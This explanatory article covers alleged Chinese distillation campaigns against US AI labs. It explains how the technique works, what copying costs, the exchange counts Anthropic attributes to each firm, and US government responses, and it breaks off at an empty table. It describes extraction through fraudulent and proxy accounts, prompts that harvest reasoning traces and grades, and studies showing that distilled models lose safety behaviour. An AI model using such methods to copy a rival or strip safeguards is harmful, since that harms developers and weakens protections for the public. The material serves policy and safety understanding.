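# Industrial-scale theft and sabotage of US AI labs by foreign firms, and how the United States enforces against them

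## What foreign firms can take from a US AI lab

American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. These companies and several US agencies accuse foreign firms, most of them Chinese, of taking the results of that work without permission. Most accusations concern copying, in which the firms allegedly put millions of questions to American models through false accounts and trained their own models on the answers. Others concern stolen files. China's government rejects the accusations, and its embassy in Washington called the complaints about copying a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", CNN reported in September 2026.

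### How a frontier model is built and sold

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with the code that runs it. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds in training data (text, images, computer code), and a program measures how badly the model predicts each piece, then shifts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Developers later train the model further on worked examples and on its own graded attempts at tasks. Much of its skill at programming and long multi-step work comes from that later stage.

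All of this runs on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. OpenAI trained and improved ChatGPT on tens of thousands of them, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. The number a developer needs depends on the power of each chip, the size of the model, the amount of data and how long the developer will wait.

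By the end of training, a lab owns many things a rival would want. Anyone with the model's weights and enough chips can run it. The training data includes examples that the lab paid people to write or grade. The code includes the training code and the software that keeps thousands of chips busy and recovers when one fails. Rivals would also want hardware designs, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft make their own AI chips.

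Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Chinese open-weight models have gained users because customers can adapt them, run them outside the cloud and usually pay less, as CNN noted. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access instead. Customers can use an app, connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), or rent the model from a cloud provider. In every case, the customer sends a request and gets back an output without receiving the weights.

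Labs measure and price this traffic in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When they report copying, they count it in exchanges, each consisting of one prompt and the model's answer. Many models write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. These traces are unusually good material for training another model, and labs often hide them or show only a summary.

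Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The technique is legitimate in itself. Frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is over distillation campaigns, which are organised efforts to collect a rival's outputs for training without its permission.

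### Copying, file theft and sabotage

A firm can copy a model's abilities from its outputs without breaking into the lab. It needs accounts, money for tokens, many well-chosen prompts, and its own chips to train its own model. If the lab refuses to serve the firm's country, the firm must also hide where it is based. Three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, have described the routes that Chinese firms allegedly use. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists them: APIs, cloud providers, aggregators that offer access to other companies' models, shared premium subscriptions, and proxy networks. Proxy resellers sell access to models that their buyers are not allowed to use directly. The agencies report that people in this grey market call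 such services "transfer stations".

The copier gets training data, but not the teacher's weights, code or hardware design. According to Anthropic, the copier may want answers good enough to train the student on directly, or tens of thousands of distinct tasks that the student can practise by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Either way, the student improves mainly in the areas the prompts covered, and the copier still has to build and train it.

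Copied models may also lack the original's safeguards, though American accounts differ on which ones. In its post, Anthropic says copies are unlikely to keep the protections that stop a model from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks, but it reports no test of this on a copied model. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned instead about losing guardrails meant to keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

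The lab still has its weights, its customers can still use the model, and it may have collected fees from the copier. But it has lost part of its lead over competitors, and with that some of the return on its investment. It can also keep a record of what the copier took, since every exchange passes through its own servers or those of a cloud partner.

Stealing files is different because the thief needs inside access, either as an employee with permission to open the files or as an intruder who has broken into the network. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported in September 2026 that attackers with a range of motives had gone after "proprietary AI models and source code", and it counted model weights among the high-value targets, according to CNN.

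How much a thief gains depends on what they steal. Weights are the model itself, so a thief with enough chips can run it immediately and retrain it to stop refusing requests. They don't have to train a second model on the first one's answers, which would leave gaps where the prompts lacked coverage. Code and hardware designs give a rival the lab's methods, which take longer to produce results but can also help with later models. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a federal jury convicted of trade-secret theft in January 2026, took this second kind of material. According to the US State Department, he claimed that his Chinese start-up could replicate Google's AI infrastructure (AP, *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

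When someone copies a lab's files, the lab usually still has them, but they are no longer secret. That matters legally because a trade secret is information that gets its value from being secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights on a locked server fit that definition fairly easily, while answers that a lab sells to millions of customers fit it less easily, even though officials tend to use the word "theft" for both.

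Sabotage is deliberate damage to a lab's systems, data, models or ability to work. Copying or theft requires only the ability to read files, but a saboteur must be able to alter or delete them, or cut off a service the lab depends on. He might erase training data, slip corrupted examples into it, or tamper with the code behind a long training run so that the finished model is slightly worse in ways nobody notices for months. This doesn't give his employer a model, but it weakens a competitor, which may lose what he attacked or still have it and not know whether it works.

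The main public complaints against Chinese AI firms are about copying. Anthropic, for instance, accuses three of them of collecting its models' outputs but does not allege any damage to its systems. Google's report comes somewhat closer to describing sabotage. It mentions extortion, which can involve a threat to destroy data, and the theft of computing quotas, which deprives the owner of computing capacity. But it covers hackers of many kinds and motives, so it is weak evidence about rival AI developers.

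### Why a Chinese firm would want the outputs

Chips are part of what foreign firms can take. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and extended the rules a year later to less capable chips and more countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Chinese companies then turned to renting remote access to Nvidia chips bought by data centres in Southeast Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

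In November 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted the renting of computing power. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts to serve such a customer. Khaleej Times equates 790 million of these units with nearly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. By comparison, OpenAI used tens of thousands of GPUs for ChatGPT.

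A developer with too few chips has good reason to use them on lessons that others have already worked out. China does have some chips, though they are scarce. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. The claim rests on DePue's own research.

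It is unclear how far distillation can substitute for computing power. Anthropic argues that distillation lets Chinese labs close the gap that export controls are meant to maintain, but also that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. Both can be true if distillation spares developers much of the search for good training data but they still need chips to train their models. Anthropic has a stake in this argument because it has consistently supported export controls, and fast Chinese progress through engineering alone would weaken the case for them. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, also calls on the White House to develop further policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced semiconductors.

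Copying a model also saves money, because the copier pays by the token for finished answers, while the lab that trained the original paid for failed experiments, specialists to write and grade examples, and the computing behind each attempt. Anthropic claims that competitors can acquire capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently, but it gives no figure. Kratsios made a narrower claim, that the campaigns let foreign firms release models that *appear* to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Beijing denies that Chinese developers rely on such copying, and its foreign ministry attributes the country's progress in AI to self-reliance and strength in science and technology.

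A Chinese firm willing to pay the list price could not buy API access from OpenAI. OpenAI lists the countries where it supports its API and warns that it may block or suspend accounts that use or offer access anywhere else. In 2024 the company told users in China, including Hong Kong, that it would cut them off, and the block followed in July. China was missing from the list at the time, along with Russia, Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela, according to heise online's *OpenAI warns Chinese*. The Chinese government had long barred ChatGPT, so Chinese developers had used the API to reach OpenAI's models, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

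Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude, its family of models, in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused Chinese-controlled companies wherever they operate. Some groups had kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries, Anthropic wrote in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The ban covers any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, according to Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic said it imposed the ban because legal requirements can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

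These bans make it harder to distinguish distillers from ordinary users in China. Since no customer there can buy access openly, a programmer in Shanghai who wants help with his code and a lab that is harvesting training data may well use the same reseller. Heise online reported that companies were already running such services through servers abroad in 2024, and Anthropic describes one proxy network that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A Chinese user behind a proxy has probably broken the lab's terms of service, but using a proxy is not enough to show that he is distilling its models.

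### Chronology

The US government has complained about distillation but has so far based its penalties on other grounds. It imposed the October 2026 sanctions over stolen files. For the November trade listing of an Alibaba subsidiary, the Commerce Department cited a "significant risk" of involvement in chip smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling*.

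- January 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, releases its reasoning model R1, which many observers call a "Sputnik moment" for the United States, as Just Security recalls.
- February 2026: Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and OpenAI makes a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee, Defense One (2026) reports.
- 23 April 2026: Kratsios sends federal agency heads a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Axios.
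- September 2026: The NSA, CISA and FBI issue a joint advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, as reported in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).
- 19 October 2026: The State Department sanctions Ding's start-up, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three affiliates; MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.
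- 23 November 2026: The Commerce Department puts the cloud company Megaspeed, five related firms and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex on the Entity List, whose members need a licence, usually refused, to receive US-controlled goods and technology; Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*.

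## How a model's abilities are copied through its public interface

Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink models they already owned. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described how to transfer what a large, slow network had learned to a small one that was cheap enough to run for many users. The original method uses information that a paying customer never sees, so someone who copies a model through its public interface has to use a cruder version.

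### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A network that labels pictures computes a score for every possible label, then turns the scores into probabilities. Usually one label gets nearly all of the probability, but Hinton and colleagues pointed out that the small probabilities of the other labels are informative too. For a picture of a BMW, a network might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the probability of "carrot". A student network trained on all the probabilities therefore gets a hint that cars look more like trucks than like vegetables, which the label "BMW" alone doesn't provide.

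The difficulty is that very small probabilities hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided all the scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before converting them. If $v_i$ is the teacher's score for answer $i$ and $z_i$ is the student's, then the teacher's probability $p_i$ and the student's probability $q_i$ are

$$p_i=\frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

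Normally $T=1$. Suppose the teacher's scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 99.75, 0.25 and 0.005 percent. At $T=5$ they are about 70, 21 and 9 percent. The order hasn't changed, but the gap between truck and carrot is now big enough for the student to learn from.

Training then makes the following loss as small as possible:

$$L=\lambda\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log q_i\Big)+(1-\lambda)\Big(-\log q_c^{(T=1)}\Big)$$

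The first bracket compares the two models and is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The second is the ordinary training loss, which grows as the student gives the correct answer, $c$, a lower probability at the normal temperature. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two brackets. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the correct answers than on the teacher's probabilities. A higher temperature weakens the training signal from the first bracket by a factor of roughly $T^2$. Multiplying by $T^2$ corrects for this, since otherwise changing the temperature would also change the balance.

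The researchers tried this on handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network, the student, made 146 with ordinary training, but 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one number to make up for the missing digit, the student recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for the other digits contained information about how much each looked like a 3.

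### Learning from text alone

At every step of its answer, a language model gives a probability to each token that could come next and then picks one. The customer gets only the chosen tokens. The researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this rules out the technical form of distillation, because APIs don't expose the information it needs. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, does not reveal its probabilities, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained their student models on its text instead in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. The word "distillation" now covers this kind of training too, and RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* distinguishes Hinton's technical meaning from the looser one common today.

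Without the teacher's $p_i$, a copier cannot compute the first bracket of the loss. What he can do is treat each answer that the teacher wrote as if it were the correct one. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{text}}=-\sum_t \log q(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Minimizing this is the same as maximizing the probability that the student produces the teacher's exact answer. For each token in the answer, the training program computes how likely the student was to produce it, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely.

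*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) showed that this can work surprisingly well. Kim and Rush wanted a small translation model (the student) to match a large one's (the teacher's) probabilities over whole sentences, but there are far too many possible sentences to add up. Instead, they had the teacher produce one highly rated translation of each sentence and trained the student on that. For German to English, a single such translation carried on average only 1.3 percent of the teacher's total probability. Students trained this way still beat students that matched the teacher word by word on English to German, and they did about as well on Thai to English. Kim and Rush had full access to their teacher, but the training step needs only the teacher's text, so an outsider can do it too.

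An outsider who sees only the teacher's text answers gets less information than an insider who sees its full probabilities. Kim and Rush note that if the outsider collected enough random answers to the same prompt, the text-only training loss would average out to the loss on the full probabilities. But rare answers seldom turn up. Hinton and colleagues mention an image of a 2 to which the teacher might give a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3. An insider can read that probability directly, while an outsider would have to pay for about a million queries to expect to see a 3 once.

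Distillation doesn't recover the teacher's weights, and distillers don't try to extract them. *DistillGuard* (2026) reports that in 2024 researchers used carefully built queries to extract small parts of commercial models, their projection layers.

### What reasoning, grades and practice tasks add

Anthropic reports that Chinese labs used Claude for more than plain answers. In a hypothetical case where a lab asks Claude to fix a bug in a program, the plain answer is the repaired program, and a student model trained on it learns to write that repair.

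Some of the prompts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. For the buggy program, the copier would get an explanation of which line looked wrong, what the program should have done there and why the repair works. He can train on this text with the same loss as before, but the student now learns a method it can apply to other bugs. Because the prompt asks for a reconstruction, the text may not show how Claude actually reached its answer, but this hardly matters to the copier as long as the steps are sound.

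An accidental experiment gives some idea of how much the reasoning steps help a student model. Ma and colleagues rewrote a teacher model's solutions to school mathematics problems to make them less useful for copying. A small student scored 57.7 percent after training on the original solutions and 8.6 percent after training on the rewritten ones. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that the median solution in the published rewrites had shrunk from 240 words to two. A two-word solution is close to a bare answer, but this isn't a clean test of leaving out the reasoning, since Ma and colleagues meant to spoil the data. The paper also found that students gained some ability from the summaries that commercial models show in place of their full reasoning.

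The one sample prompt that Anthropic has published also asks for reasoning. The prompt, which Anthropic describes as an approximation of prompts it saw repeatedly and at scale, casts the model as an expert data analyst and requests insights "supported by complete and transparent reasoning". *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a variant in which the copier submits a chain of reasoning and asks the teacher to criticise and improve it.

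DeepSeek's prompts also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria, according to Anthropic. This made Claude a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. In the example, the student would write several repairs of its own for each program and the teacher would give each repair a score $r$. Training then changes the student's weights, written $\theta$, so as to raise the average score:

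$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here the student writes the answer $y$, which came from the teacher in the text-only loss, and the teacher only scores it. The student therefore gets feedback on its own mistakes, many of which would never appear in the teacher's answers. A grader is also useful for questions no test can settle, such as whether the explanation of a repair is clear. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a copier may ask for the reasoning behind a grade, and so learn which criteria the teacher applied and how it weighed them.

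Probably no one has gained much from this so far. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that nobody could afford to use the strongest models as graders throughout reinforcement learning, and that the gain would be modest anyway because such grading is messy. He thinks DeepSeek more likely used the small number of exchanges Anthropic reported to get an in-house model started or to run a minor experiment. The Frontier Model Forum also describes a way to create rewards without asking the teacher for grades. The copier trains a separate program to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, then trains the student until the program can no longer tell them apart.

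Copiers may also want practice tasks for reinforcement learning, as Anthropic reports. A teacher could write thousands of buggy programs, along with tests that a correct repair must pass. The student attempts a repair, the copier's computers run the tests, and the result is the reward. The copier doesn't have to pay for any repairs from the teacher, and the student isn't limited to repairs the teacher would have produced. Lambert reports that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of preparing training data, especially prompts that come with a working environment for later reinforcement learning.

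The student model still has to generate its own attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, because another model's attempts are not an adequate substitute. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning, as Lambert notes in Interconnects. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer whose company, Zyphra, also distils from other models, likewise describes the copied text as mostly starting material. It attributes the big gains to later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important as labs spend more on reinforcement learning, though he expects it to remain very useful when a developer enters a field where its models are weak.

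### What the answers might cost

An illustrative calculation gives a sense of the money involved. The largest campaign in Anthropic's report ran to 13 million exchanges. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long, which is an assumption, then the copier collected

$$13{,}000{,}000\times 2{,}000=26{,}000{,}000{,}000\ \text{tokens}$$

Twenty-six billion tokens is a large amount of training text. The RLHF Book puts Stanford Alpaca, a well-known training set from 2023, at about 10 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, at about 10 billion. At an assumed price of $20 per million output tokens, the 26 billion tokens would cost $520,000.

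The length of the answers matters more than the price. Lambert guesses in the Interconnects post that each exchange uses 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, five to twelve times the assumption above.

| Assumed tokens per exchange | Tokens in 13 million exchanges | Bill at 20 dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26 billion | 520,000 dollars |
| 10,000 | 130 billion | 2.6 million dollars |
| 25,000 | 325 billion | 6.5 million dollars |

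Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a reported training cost of roughly $6 million for DeepSeek's R1. The answers would cost about a twelfth of that on the lowest assumption and slightly more than all of it on the highest. These figures exclude the prompts, which labs also bill for, and the copier's own training costs. So copying may not be cheap by the standards of a developer that trains as frugally as DeepSeek says it does.

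Copying a model's answers costs little by the standards of the American labs, which invest billions of dollars in computing for training, according to Just Security. Even a bill of 6.5 million dollars is less than one percent of one billion. It is also small next to the gap in computing spending between Anthropic and some Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

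### Why safeguards may not survive the copying

A stronger teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. Lambert writes in Interconnects that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. He adds that makers of open training sets have struggled to switch to the strongest teachers available, and that a smaller model is often a better teacher. Students also pick up unwanted habits from their teachers, which he says is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude.

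Safeguards are easy to lose because the copier doesn't need to send requests that trigger them. Someone who wants a better programming model sends programming tasks, which the teacher seldom has reason to refuse. The student therefore has few examples from which to learn to refuse requests such as help with a weapon. Training on a model's output also doesn't reproduce safeguards that are separate from the model, such as the filters mentioned in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025), which check output before the customer sees it.

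The student usually has some safety training of its own, but further training can damage it even when the new text is harmless. Jahan and Sun trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron, a medical model, for about 12 dollars. They then gave each model 50 dangerous medical requests. The copy gave unsafe answers to 86 percent of them, Meditron to 66 percent and the original Llama to 46 percent. Because Meditron itself often gave unsafe answers, the experiment is weak evidence of how a well-protected model's safeguards would fare, but it does show that training on harmless medical text raised Llama's rate of unsafe answers from 46 to 86 percent.

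*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of damage in three families of models. The researchers trained small models on harmless instructions, using a larger model from the same family as the teacher, and measured how often each student complied with harmful requests. On one benchmark, the rate for Google's Gemma rose from 16 to 51 percent. On another, Llama went from 12 to 40 percent and Alibaba's Qwen from 18 to 31. Leaving out the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's reduced the damage. Gemma then rose only to 19 percent and Qwen barely changed, but Llama still reached 30 percent.

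These students could see the teacher's probabilities, which a copier working through an API cannot. That difference may not matter much, since ordinary fine-tuning without a teacher also did a lot of harm. It took Gemma to 53 percent on the same benchmark, slightly worse than distillation did. For Llama, though, distillation was clearly more damaging, so Budathoki and colleagues don't settle how much of the problem comes from the teacher and how much from any further training.

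Zhang and colleagues tried to copy a model's safeguards by collecting its refusals, using the same kind of access that a copier has, but none of the three open-weight models they trained became safer overall. They sent o1-mini about 28,000 prompts, in ten languages, meant to provoke harmful answers, and trained the three models on its responses. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1 percent of the time. After the training, Gemma's rate rose from 5.0 to 21.6 percent, Qwen's from 5.7 to 8.3, and Llama's from 12.5 to 13.9, though Llama's change could easily be chance.

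The way o1-mini refuses may partly explain the damage. About a third of its responses were careful discussions that came close to the harmful subject but stopped before saying anything harmful. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the students learned to discuss such subjects without learning where to stop. Removing those responses reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. The students also got worse at mathematics.

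Other deliberate attempts to pass on safety have partly succeeded. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied student models that learned from stronger models how to reason about safety before answering. The students remained less safe than their teachers and could keep unsafe habits from their earlier training. *DART* (2026) describes a student that acquired its teacher's reasoning ability but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. The paper hypothesizes that distillation passes on explicit knowledge but loses implicit restraint.

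The results are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following ones. The distilled models produced toxic text slightly more often on harmless prompts (20.3 percent against 17.7), but under one kind of privacy attack they leaked private information in 50 percent of cases, compared with 97 percent for the ordinary models. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers altered a teacher model's behaviour and the student model picked up the change from seemingly unrelated data. A copied model could therefore, in principle, inherit some caution by accident.

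Most of these experiments fit Anthropic's claim that copies are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum's milder claim that copying does not "necessarily" reproduce them. But the student models were small, mostly with 2 to 14 billion weights, and none was an accused firm's copy of a frontier model. Those firms can also do their own safety training. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) follows a small model through distillation meant to teach it to refuse. When asked for tools that collect email addresses, the model at first named some. After 250 training steps it apologised but still described some, and after 500 it simply refused.

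## The reported campaigns and what makes one industrial in scale

Most of the public numbers on copying come from Anthropic, which has published counts of exchanges for six Chinese firms. Google has published a single figure, and press reports of OpenAI's accusations include none. All three labs compete with Chinese developers and would benefit if the US government acted against those developers. The federal agencies that later took up the accusations also have an interest, because they work for an administration that has promised to counter the copying.

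### The labs' reports of February 2026

In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", both its own and those of other American labs, as Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* reports. Some of the attempts allegedly used "new, obfuscated methods". In the quoted passage, OpenAI alleges attempts, which is a weaker charge than successful copying, and does not say how much DeepSeek collected. The memo was also lobbying, since OpenAI was writing to lawmakers who could penalise a competitor.

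Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* by the cybersecurity columnist Uren (2026). Uren doesn't name the attacker.

In a post on 23 February, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 13 million to MiniMax. It alleged that the three firms used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them.

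According to Anthropic, each firm wanted something different from Claude. MiniMax concentrated on programming and on getting a model to use software tools in a sensible order. Moonshot also sought material on data analysis, interpreting images and operating a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek, besides its requests for reasoning and grading, asked for politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

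The three counts add up to about 16.5 million exchanges. MiniMax accounts for nearly 80 percent of them and DeepSeek for less than 1 percent. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. But Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each must have handled more than 3,400 exchanges on average, while the accounts behind the other two campaigns averaged fewer than 600.

Some of those accounts may also have served ordinary customers. The proxy network that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If those accounts are among the 24,000, Anthropic had to separate the two kinds of traffic before counting, and its post doesn't explain how. The post also includes only one approximate prompt and no traffic logs, so outsiders can't check the totals.

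The number of exchanges is an uneven measure of how much useful data a campaign collected. When a model works on a program with tools, it requests a command and gets the result back as a new prompt, so a single task can take dozens of exchanges. Assuming 50 exchanges per task, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have come from 260,000 tasks. A request to grade an answer or write out the reasoning behind it needs only one exchange. MiniMax had about 87 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but it may have collected far fewer than 87 times as many useful examples.

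### Alibaba and the later counts

In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused a much larger company, Alibaba. It alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that Anthropic sent the letter to senators and White House officials and identified software engineering and multi-step reasoning as the targets.

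Anthropic wanted the government to act on this letter. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), it urged lawmakers to "penalize bad behavior" by Chinese labs and pointed out that Alibaba has a New York stock listing and American investors. It also argued that the copying would help China's military and turn American research spending into a subsidy for rivals. Anthropic chose what to count and had a reason to present a large number, though that doesn't make the count wrong.

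The 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days average 640,000 a day, or about 26 per account. A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send that many. If Alibaba's own programmers used Claude through resellers for help with their jobs, they would also produce a lot of traffic about software engineering. The accusation therefore depends less on the total than on Anthropic's evidence that the operators wanted the answers for training.

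Anthropic published new counts in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including distillation, fraud and surveillance. The report attributes campaigns to seven Chinese labs, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives figures for five of them. One is Zhipu, also called Z.AI. The table adds the June letter's figure and gives a daily average for each count.

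| Firm | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

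The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they can't be added together. Even if every exchange in the June letter also appears in the September count, that leaves at least 122 million others. If these all came after 5 June, Alibaba's daily traffic more than tripled, to about 2.2 million exchanges, around the time that Anthropic accused it. Anthropic may instead have later traced more of the May traffic to Alibaba, and the totals don't show which happened.

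DeepSeek's numbers rose even more. At its July rate, it would have passed the February total of 150,000 in a little over four hours. Some of the increase may reflect Anthropic getting better at recognising DeepSeek's traffic rather than more copying.

*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, but the short article gives no count. Two competing labs have now each accused both DeepSeek and Moonshot, which is somewhat better evidence than one lab's word. Only Anthropic has published counts for MiniMax and Alibaba.

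### The White House memo

Kratsios's memo of 23 April (NSTM-4) made the labs' complaint a government position. He named no company, but wrote that the government had information pointing to foreign entities, mostly in China, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

The memo's subject is "adversarial distillation", which Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarises as the extraction of capabilities through coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaking (using prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). Kratsios called the campaigns "deliberate", "industrial-scale", "surreptitious" and "unauthorized", words that describe how the copiers behave. The only quantity in the passages that Uren and Defense One quote is "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". That figure may come from Anthropic,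 which had published its own count of 24,000 accounts two months earlier.

Kratsios conceded that copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He wrote that they appear comparable only on "select benchmarks", meaning some of the standard tests developers use to compare models.

He promised that the administration would share information about the campaigns with American companies, help the companies coordinate, work with them on best practices for finding and stopping the copying, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren compared the plan to the steps Washington had taken, to little effect, during twenty years of Chinese intellectual property theft, and he thought it should have included tighter controls on chips. He granted that the measures were reasonable and would make some difference.

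The State Department soon named the firms that Kratsios had left out. It sent a cable warning other countries about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Anthropic had accused the same three firms in February.

### The agencies' advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further than the memo in their joint advisory of 8 September, AA26-251A. They allege that six firms have extracted billions of tokens from American models, in millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024, and they list which models each firm targeted. The table draws on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

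| Firm | American models it allegedly copied | What it allegedly improved |
|---|---|---|
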